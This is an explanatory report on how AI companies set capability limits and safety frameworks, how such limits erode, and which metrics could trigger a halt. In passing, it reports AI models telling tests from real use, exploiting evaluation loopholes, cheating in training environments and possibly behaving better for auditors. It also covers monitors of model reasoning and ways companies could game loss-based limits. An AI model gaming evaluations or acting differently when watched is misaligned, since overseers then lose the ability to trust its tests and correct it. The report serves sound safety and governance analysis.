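# Designing limits on AI capability that stop visibly instead of eroding quietly

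## What a capability limit promises and how it can fail

A capability limit is an AI company's promise to stop training, using or releasing stronger models once they reach a stated level of ability, unless the company can show that it has the resulting risks under control. These promises come from frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 they have published their limits in safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks such as AI help with biological weapons. The companies write the frameworks, test their own models against them, and decide what the results mean.

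A limit can fail openly, when a company announces that a model has crossed it and carries on anyway. It can also erode quietly, through small changes to definitions, tests and wording, none of which amounts to a decision to drop it. Outsiders find this erosion hard to contest because there is no single event to object to.

### From training run to release

A developer first pretrains a frontier model by feeding a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the next fragment of text well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that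 gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after pretraining, including ones that let a model use more computing power on each answer. A developer can therefore make an existing model considerably more able without pretraining a new one.

Next, employees start using the model, a stage called internal deployment. They can have it write code and run experiments for its successor. Release comes last, usually through an app or a paid interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. Some developers publish the weights instead, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's refusals.

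A halt stops some or all of this work until the developer meets a stated condition, and it can apply at any of these points. A halt on release alone protects the public from misuse but leaves the developer free to use the model to build a stronger one. A halt on internal deployment prevents that use. A halt on training keeps the stronger model from existing, and requires the developer to give up the most.

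The frameworks require safeguards at different stages. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a model with "High" capability may not be released to users until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and "Critical" capability also calls for safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for adequate protection of the weights even during further development, but requires its other safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. For models that could speed up AI research, this requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development.

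OpenAI has since argued for checks earlier in the sequence. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, OpenAI's models had to pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

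### The if-then commitment

Most of these policies rest on the if-then commitment: if a model reaches ability X, the developer must have safeguard Y in place or stop until it does. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 19 September of that year, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published a beta version of its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

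Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model hits the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (greater than 10 percent, for instance) of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing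 development when the warning signs appear, before the model reaches the tripwire.

The commitment appeals partly because people who disagree about AI can still agree on it. Those who think the dangerous ability will arrive soon expect safeguards to follow soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky saw voluntary promises as prototypes for regulation and did not expect them to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

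Governments took up the idea quickly. On 21 May 2024 the UK published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, a set of pledges accepted by sixteen companies and later by four more. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to explain how they would stay below them. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. This promise is strong, but it includes no numerical threshold, and each company chooses its own thresholds with input from governments "as appropriate".

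METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. After this count, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all watch for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons or automate AI research. Each company sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt, and keeps the right to revise them. The companies largely make these decisions internally. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the outcome. An outside review, *Google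 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found that the latest version of DeepMind's framework is an improvement but still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

The three differ most on the "otherwise stop" part. OpenAI's 2025 text bars deployment of a model with High capability until safeguards are sufficient, though the company was rewriting the document in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). DeepMind allows external deployment only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has said explicitly that the company may pause development even where the policy does not require it.

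### Why verification is the weak link

An if-then commitment takes effect only when somebody establishes that its condition has been met. This requires verification, which means using tests, monitoring or other evidence to show what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates the ability to track risk from the ability to restrain development. An if-then commitment makes restraint depend on tracking, so a company that intends to stop and has a good procedure for stopping may still carry on because nobody could tell that the condition had been met.

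Capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. Completing a hard task demonstrates the ability, unless the model had memorized the answer, but a failure may only mean that the testers prompted it badly or didn't give it a tool it needed. Karnofsky concluded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out a dangerous ability.

Developers got around this for a while by testing models on tasks much easier than the dangerous ones. A model that cannot answer textbook biology questions is unlikely to guide anyone through building a weapon, so a poor score settles the question without a further trial. A good score does not show that a model could give that guidance, but developers can no longer use the test to rule it out. They then need realistic trials with human participants, which cost more and take longer, while the next model is already in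 training.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Bengio and colleagues note that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

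A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability limit can act as though it might have. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with additional safeguards. But a company has to choose this caution, and if its promise doesn't cover uncertainty, the people who most want to proceed will make that choice.

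### One invented limit, eroded five ways

Suppose a developer called Northfield publishes this promise: "Every three months we will give our best model forty research projects that would each take a skilled engineer a month. Unless we can show that the model fails at more than half, we will stop training stronger models until outside reviewers approve our safeguards." The promise has one exception, which applies if a less careful rival is close to building a stronger model.

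The erosion could start with the threshold. Northfield's model completes nineteen projects, one short of the threshold. Its researchers now point out, reasonably, that month-long projects are a poor stand-in for what they fear, an AI that can replace a whole research team. They redefine the threshold to match, and the model is now far below it. Real thresholds move as well. Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels in March 2025, and in May 2026 revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". These changes may well be improvements, but an outsider who sees only the new definition will struggle to tell whether it corrects the threshold or weakens it. DeepMind also sets an "alert threshold" below the real one as an early warning. When a model reaches it, staff can raise it if they judge that the risk is acceptable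 and the real threshold is still distant.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that someone writing a limit in 2020 might have called for a pause once AI pretended to share its makers' goals, and that models have since done so or come close. This broke no actual commitment, but it shows how readily people's sense of which abilities are alarming shifts as the technology advances.

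The threshold can also stay the same while the test gets weaker. Northfield keeps its forty projects but gives the model one attempt at each instead of ten, so the score drops even though the model has not changed. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and disclosed several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the policy mentioned. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, and it deserves credit for disclosing the lapses. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing produces poor tests. When models improve quickly, doubling the interval might matter, although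 the three-day delay hardly did.

A few words can shift the burden of proof. Northfield must show that its model fails. If the sentence instead read "we will stop if testing shows that the model succeeds at half or more", the outcome would be the same when results are clear, but unclear results would let training continue instead of stopping it. DeepMind's framework contains both kinds of wording. A model counts as an acceptable risk if assessment indicates that it has reached none of the listed levels, which favors proceeding. But doubt is enough to place a model at the level for stealth and situational awareness, which it reaches once its abilities are such that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

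A limit can also fail through its exceptions. Karnofsky recommended "escape clauses" much like Northfield's, so that careful developers would not have to lose the lead to careless ones. The reasoning is sound, but in a close race some rival is nearly always about to build something stronger, so the exception can apply almost all the time. DeepMind has a milder version of this clause. When it judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what is already on the market, because if an equally capable rival model has weak safeguards, one more such model adds little risk. This is true of any single release, but if every developer reasons the same way, the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

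Finally, the company can edit the text, so that "we will stop" becomes "we will consider whether to pause". Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026. It keeps a public log of changes and has published marked-up comparisons for several versions, so a patient reader can find each edit, but working out their combined effect is harder.

By this stage Northfield has trained a far stronger model without violating its policy, and no one there could say when the limit ended.

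### What would count as a visible stop

The alternative is a visible stop, a halt with four parts that people outside the company can each see:

- **The trigger** is the event that sets off the halt, which the company has described in advance. For Northfield, it is a test round in which the company cannot show that the model failed at more than half the projects.
- **The start** is a date and a scope: which training runs end, which models employees must stop using, and what work may continue.
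- **Observance** is evidence, while the halt lasts, that the stopped work has really stopped.
- **The end** is the moment when the company meets its restart condition, the thing it must show before work resumes. At Northfield, outside reviewers have to approve the safeguards.

A limit that lacks any of these can erode quietly. If the trigger isn't fixed beforehand, a company can present an ordinary product delay as a safety halt, or deny that it ever reached its limit. If the scope isn't stated, the halt may cover one training run while a matching run continues under another name. Without a restart condition, the company resumes work when it no longer wants to wait.

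Evidence that a limit is being observed is probably the hardest part to supply. A large training run needs a great many chips, which outsiders can look for. But Carlsmith points out that research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than access to computing power, and a company could continue it during a halt on training. OpenAI has given a cause for its pause and dated it from 20 September to 1 October 2026, but this is the company's own account.

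Any such arrangement can be judged by whether it is legible and whether it is binding. A limit is legible if an informed outsider can work out, from the text and the published evidence, whether a model has reached it and whether the company complied. It is binding if the company cannot simply decide to carry on. Northfield's original promise was fairly legible, with a number, a schedule and a consequence, but it was not binding, because the board could repeal it in an afternoon. A secret government order would be binding but not legible, since Northfield would have to obey it and the public could not tell whether it had.

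Law can make a voluntary promise partly binding. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each company chooses what its framework promises, so a developer that has promised only to consider a pause can comply by considering one, even if it decides not to pause.

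## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

Before a company can promise to stop at a limit, it has to choose what to measure. Developers, lawmakers and researchers have mainly considered four quantities: dangerous abilities shown in tests, the computing power used in training, a combined score on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Tests of dangerous abilities most directly measure what people fear, but they can only be run on a finished model. A developer can calculate computing power before training starts, but it has become a poor guide to what the model will be able to do.

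### Dangerous abilities

Safety frameworks rely mostly on direct tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. If 10 percent succeed alone and 25 percent succeed with help, the model adds 15 percentage points. A company can set its capability threshold at an increase like this.

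Only people with access to the model can repeat such a trial, and the warning comes late, after the developer has built the model. A company could also get a reassuring result without lying, for example by giving the novices too little time to learn how to use the model. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that if-then commitments give them. Some tests no longer produce clear results, and even a clear result can be hard to turn into a threshold.

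METR's time horizon, a well-known measure of ability at software work, shows why. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The invented developer Northfield tied its promise to month-long projects, and with an error of that size its "month" could be 13 days or ten weeks.

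Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A company that sets its early warning at a tenth of the real threshold might get plenty of notice or very little, depending on where the threshold lies.

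### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common approximation for pretraining is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. A model with one trillion weights and 16 trillion tokens of text takes about $10^{26}$ operations. The developer knows both numbers in advance, so no other measure warns earlier. Outsiders can partly check the figure too, from the chips and electricity that the run uses.

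California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations to define a frontier model. That threshold now misses much of the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute.

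If these methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that took $10^{26}$ operations in 2024 would take a quarter of that in 2026. A fixed limit would then allow more capable models each year without anyone editing it. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to $10^{25}$, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心). At the hypothetical halving rate, a tenfold cut would offset a little over three years of progress.

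A developer that wants to stay under a compute limit can also move work out of the final training run, for example by using a large model to write training data for a smaller one. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. This is a reason to focus more on the total compute a company uses for research, which some people want to cap, and less on the size of any single run.

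### Capability indices

A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. As the reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In a common form of that theory, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$P_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(\theta_m-d_b)}}$$

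where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A statistical fit estimates all these numbers together. Two models can therefore get comparable scores without taking the same tests, and when models max out an old benchmark, researchers can add a harder one to the same scale.

Anyone can compute an index from public results, but only for models that the public can use. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of these are internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, according to the companion notes *Epoch AI*. On the AECI, the strongest Claude model on sale in early December 2026, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A model that Anthropic was using only internally had reached 186.3 in November. An outsider relying on released models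 would have been about seven points behind, which is about three months of progress at the trend of 29 points a year given in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026).

The index also comes late, because a model's score doesn't mean much until reinforcement learning is finished. Scores also depend on test settings. Anthropic ran Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which probably makes OpenAI's models look somewhat weaker than they are. A company trying to stay below a limit could make its own models look weaker by testing them with less thinking time or fewer tools.

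### How pretraining loss works

To measure pretraining loss, a developer takes a text that it has kept out of the training data and feeds it to the model one token at a time. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, the developer looks up the probability of the token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results. For a text of $N$ tokens this average, the cross-entropy, is

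$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

For this reason people also call the loss log-perplexity. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

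A model with a lower loss is usually better, but not always. Suppose model A gives the correct token a probability of 51 percent at two positions, while model B gives it 99 percent at one and 45 percent at the other, where B gives a wrong token a higher probability. Model B has the lower loss (0.40 against 0.67), but its top choice is right at only one position, while A's is right at both. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes more generally how a more confident model can have a lower perplexity than a more accurate one.

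### Pachocki's common limits

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed basing shared limits on pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, since anything that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as compression improves. If so, a fall in loss can be a sign of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Loss also doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

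Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's own code, data that companies normally keep private. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, GPT-6.2 Astra had 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had 0.732. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Pachocki also expects models to become harder to audit and more aware of tests. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027.

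These differences look tiny. GPT-4o gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 40 percent, and the November model gave it 48 percent. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 corresponds to a probability of about 50 percent. Nothing special is known to happen there, and the expectation of new abilities is an extrapolation from recent progress.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and challenge the safety arguments for them by the time anyone first uses them. They would also adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal outlines when developers would stop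 and when they could resume, but it does not specify who would decide that they had reached the milestone.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the proposal that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond to specific dangers that anyone can act on, and miss progress made after pretraining. Also, nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could reach.

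### How long a margin lasts

A company that stops at some distance from a dangerous level buys itself warning time, which equals the margin divided by the speed of progress:

$$t = \frac{m}{r}$$

This speed has increased a great deal at OpenAI. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the company's published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. A margin of 0.02 chosen in 2025 would have allowed 332 days for safety work at the old rate, but it allows only 47 at the new one.

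METR later estimated, according to 机器之心, that the loss is falling four to ten times faster than before, depending on how one fits the trend. The old rate was 0.022 a year, so at the new rate a margin of 0.02 would last between 33 and 83 days. Even 83 days is little time to develop a new kind of monitor.

Future warning times depend on what caused the change. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would be a one-off jump, and warning times would lengthen again after it. If AI models are speeding up the research, the loss could keep falling this fast or faster. The researcher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is instead an artifact of measurement, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz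 doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

Capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR researchers: models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which raises benchmark scores but not pretraining performance. The indices have had breaks at other times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. A margin based on one company's past on one measure may therefore be badly wrong for another company, or for the same company a year later.

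### One limit for several companies

Copying a loss limit from one company to another is risky because their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, may differ. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 400 nats (the unit for loss calculated with natural logarithms). If one company's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the other's into 320, the models' losses per token are 1.6 and 1.25 nats.

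| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 400 nats | 400 nats |
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Bits per byte | 0.577 | 0.577 |

Under a limit of 1.30 nats per token, Company B would have to stop while Company A carried on with an equally good model. Dividing by the length of the text itself removes the difference:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss in nats}}{\text{bytes}\times\ln 2}$$

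David Manheim raised this objection in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), published on the day of Pachocki's proposal. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple per-token limit would make its models look much closer to the threshold. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is not hard, but Manheim was also complaining about fairness, because a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a common rule needs correcting.

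Even after the adjustment, someone has to choose the text used to measure loss. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for its best internal model in November 2026, but Anthropic uses different data and different units from OpenAI. If a limit of 0.70 applied to both companies' numbers, Anthropic would have violated it since its first model. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset. That party would also need access to the raw models, including unreleased ones.

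### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's article and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He considers it a much better indicator of ability than training compute. Both companies want to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI models build better AI models that then do the same. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

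One is that loss barely registers what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan showed this by setting OpenAI's losses beside Anthropic's index, with figures that 机器之心 reproduces:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by up to 22 points. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026). This is the best supported of the three drawbacks because data from both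 companies show it.

Companies could also game this kind of limit by making their loss look high, whereas they usually worry about looking weak. Kaplan argues that they would give up almost nothing by doing so. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to a model's weights toward the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change how they do this. They could also train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from what the model has learned. Any of these changes could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for the finished model and never see its pretraining loss. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or misreport the results, which auditors could more easily detect.

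A model's loss is easy to shift. If a model always reserves 3 percent of its probability for a token that never appears, its loss rises by $-\ln 0.97$, or about 0.03, although it still ranks the real tokens exactly as before. That increase is slightly larger than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's stronger November model, and it would hide about ten weeks of improvement at the recent rate of progress.

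Larsen and colleagues give a more extreme example. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, but could still be extremely capable. They expect competent auditors to catch such crude tricks by reading the training code and data, and by briefly retraining the model to bring out anything hidden. Cases are harder when a company has a plausible technical reason for a change, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once. Manheim considers loss harder to game than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage would be trivial. Kaplan's comparison with the index seems a little generous to the index, given how much its scores depend on test settings, but loss does look easier to distort with no downside.

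Kaplan's remaining drawback concerns safety. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will probably put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models. They might also move ordinary text prediction into that later stage, where the limit wouldn't count it. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with scores for the model's performance. A badly designed environment can reward cheating, and heavier training then makes the model more likely to cheat.

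Kaplan compared four recent Claude models that went through this later training together. Their misbehavior scores in automated audits, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better for the auditors. The evidence is also thin because it covers only four models from one company.

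However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors, which are also AI models, to improve with better pretraining. On balance, Kaplan thinks it is riskier to limit pretraining alone while reinforcement learning continues unchecked.

Kaplan's counter-proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds three other measures:

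- an index such as the ECI for the finished model
- tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how far humans remain involved

These would go together with a waiting period before a company uses a new model in research, and with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's. According to 机器之心, OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to admitting them.

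The measure of research speed-up is closest to what both companies fear and probably the hardest for the public to check. Anthropic has published some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its research that AI performs and how it divides its compute. But when METR examined the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers could not work through the evidence themselves.

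### Progress that continues under a limit

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, had already made several of Kaplan's points, including that loss is easy to game and that the limit would not restrict later training. Stein-Perlman's broader objection applies to any limit on model capability, including one based on Kaplan's index. Researchers would keep finding better training methods during the halt, and capability could jump quickly if a rival stole these methods or the company lifted the limit. Stein-Perlman would therefore limit AI research itself, and adds that nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe. Manheim agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient and would prefer to stop all training until companies have agreed on rules.

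Larsen and colleagues share the worry about stored-up progress and think post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favor the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance. A delay gives safety researchers more time even if faster progress follows, and companies that have accepted one imperfect standard can extend it. They would like it much better if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

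### Setting the level

Nobody knows which ability will appear at which loss, so a company cannot set a loss limit just short of a known danger. Larsen and colleagues avoid this problem by arguing that progress should slow down now, whatever the current loss is. A company could instead use Pachocki's window to set a rough limit. At the recent rate, a developer starting from 0.732 would reach 0.70 in about 75 days and 0.68 in about four months. A limit at 0.70 would therefore have required OpenAI to stop early in 2027 unless the new monitoring was ready or progress slowed.

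The margin also has to cover progress between measurements. Northfield tests its best model every three months. At a rate of 0.156 a year, loss falls by 0.039 between tests, which is more than the distance from OpenAI's November model to 0.70. Northfield could pass one test comfortably and be inside the window at the next. Developers can measure loss during pretraining, so a limit on loss could stop a run partway through. They can't measure an index score until the model is finished, so an index limit needs a wider margin.

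If a company uses several measures, it also needs a rule for combining them. If it must stop when any one measure crosses its limit, it gains little from distorting the loss while the index still rises. If its leaders may weigh the measures together, they can use a low index score to excuse a loss that has crossed its limit.

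## Deciding what happens when tests stop giving answers

Any measure a company picks will produce some results that neither show a dangerous ability nor rule it out. A limit therefore needs a burden-of-proof rule, a decision made in advance about whether work continues or stops by default when results are inconclusive. Northfield originally promised that training would stop by default.

A company that continues by default will sometimes train or release a dangerous model, and it may not be able to undo the damage. If it stops by default, it will sometimes halt a harmless model, in which case it loses revenue, its customers lose a useful product, and a less careful rival may take the lead. Each needless halt also makes staff and investors less willing to accept the next one.

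A little arithmetic shows how much doubt should be enough. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $H$ the harm from carrying on if it is, and $C$ the cost of halting if it isn't. Carrying on costs $pH$ on average and halting costs $(1-p)C$, so halting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the loss from a needless halt, the company should stop when the probability of harm reaches 1 percent. Nobody knows the real values, but when the harm would be a catastrophe, "probably safe" is clearly far from safe enough. The company and the public would also put different values into the formula, because the company bears much of the loss from a needless halt while other people suffer most of the harm.

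If Karnofsky is right that nobody can fully rule out a dangerous ability, a company that had to stop by default until it did so could never resume work, and it would probably abandon the promise instead. The rule therefore needs a standard of proof that a company can meet. It can also set different responses for different degrees of doubt. Extra safeguards usually burden a company far less than a halt, so it makes sense to add them on much weaker evidence.

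### When doubt was enough

Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons and from stealing the model's weights. They include classifiers that screen conversations in real time and vetting of users who need an exemption. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but according to its February *Risk Report* (2026), it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need.

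In one of the tests behind this decision, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had the internet, and another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much, which was below Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold of 2.8 times. Every participant made critical mistakes.

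Claude Opus 4 scored below the threshold, which was 2.8 times the control group's score, or 70 percent. But its score had a margin of 13 points either way, and 70 percent fell within that margin. The trial was therefore too imprecise to show whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic treated the model as though it had. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent with a margin of 11 points, so even its upper end was well below 70, and Anthropic kept it under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

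"Cannot rule out" worked as a trigger here, probably in part because it was easy to act on. Anthropic had the safeguards ready, released Opus 4 with them, and didn't have to stop training. It protected later models such as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the same way, and didn't repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. The same trigger is much harder to act on when the response is a halt. OpenAI faced this problem in 2026, when it found that its Astra model might be at the Critical level.

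### Tests that run out

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. METR's original time-horizon tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and by February 2026 even an expanded set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced that spring, METR could estimate only that its time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A company with a 24-hour limit could not have told from this result whether the model had crossed it.

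Longer tasks would help, but researchers first have to time people doing them. Timing one person on each of Northfield's forty projects would take forty months of skilled work.

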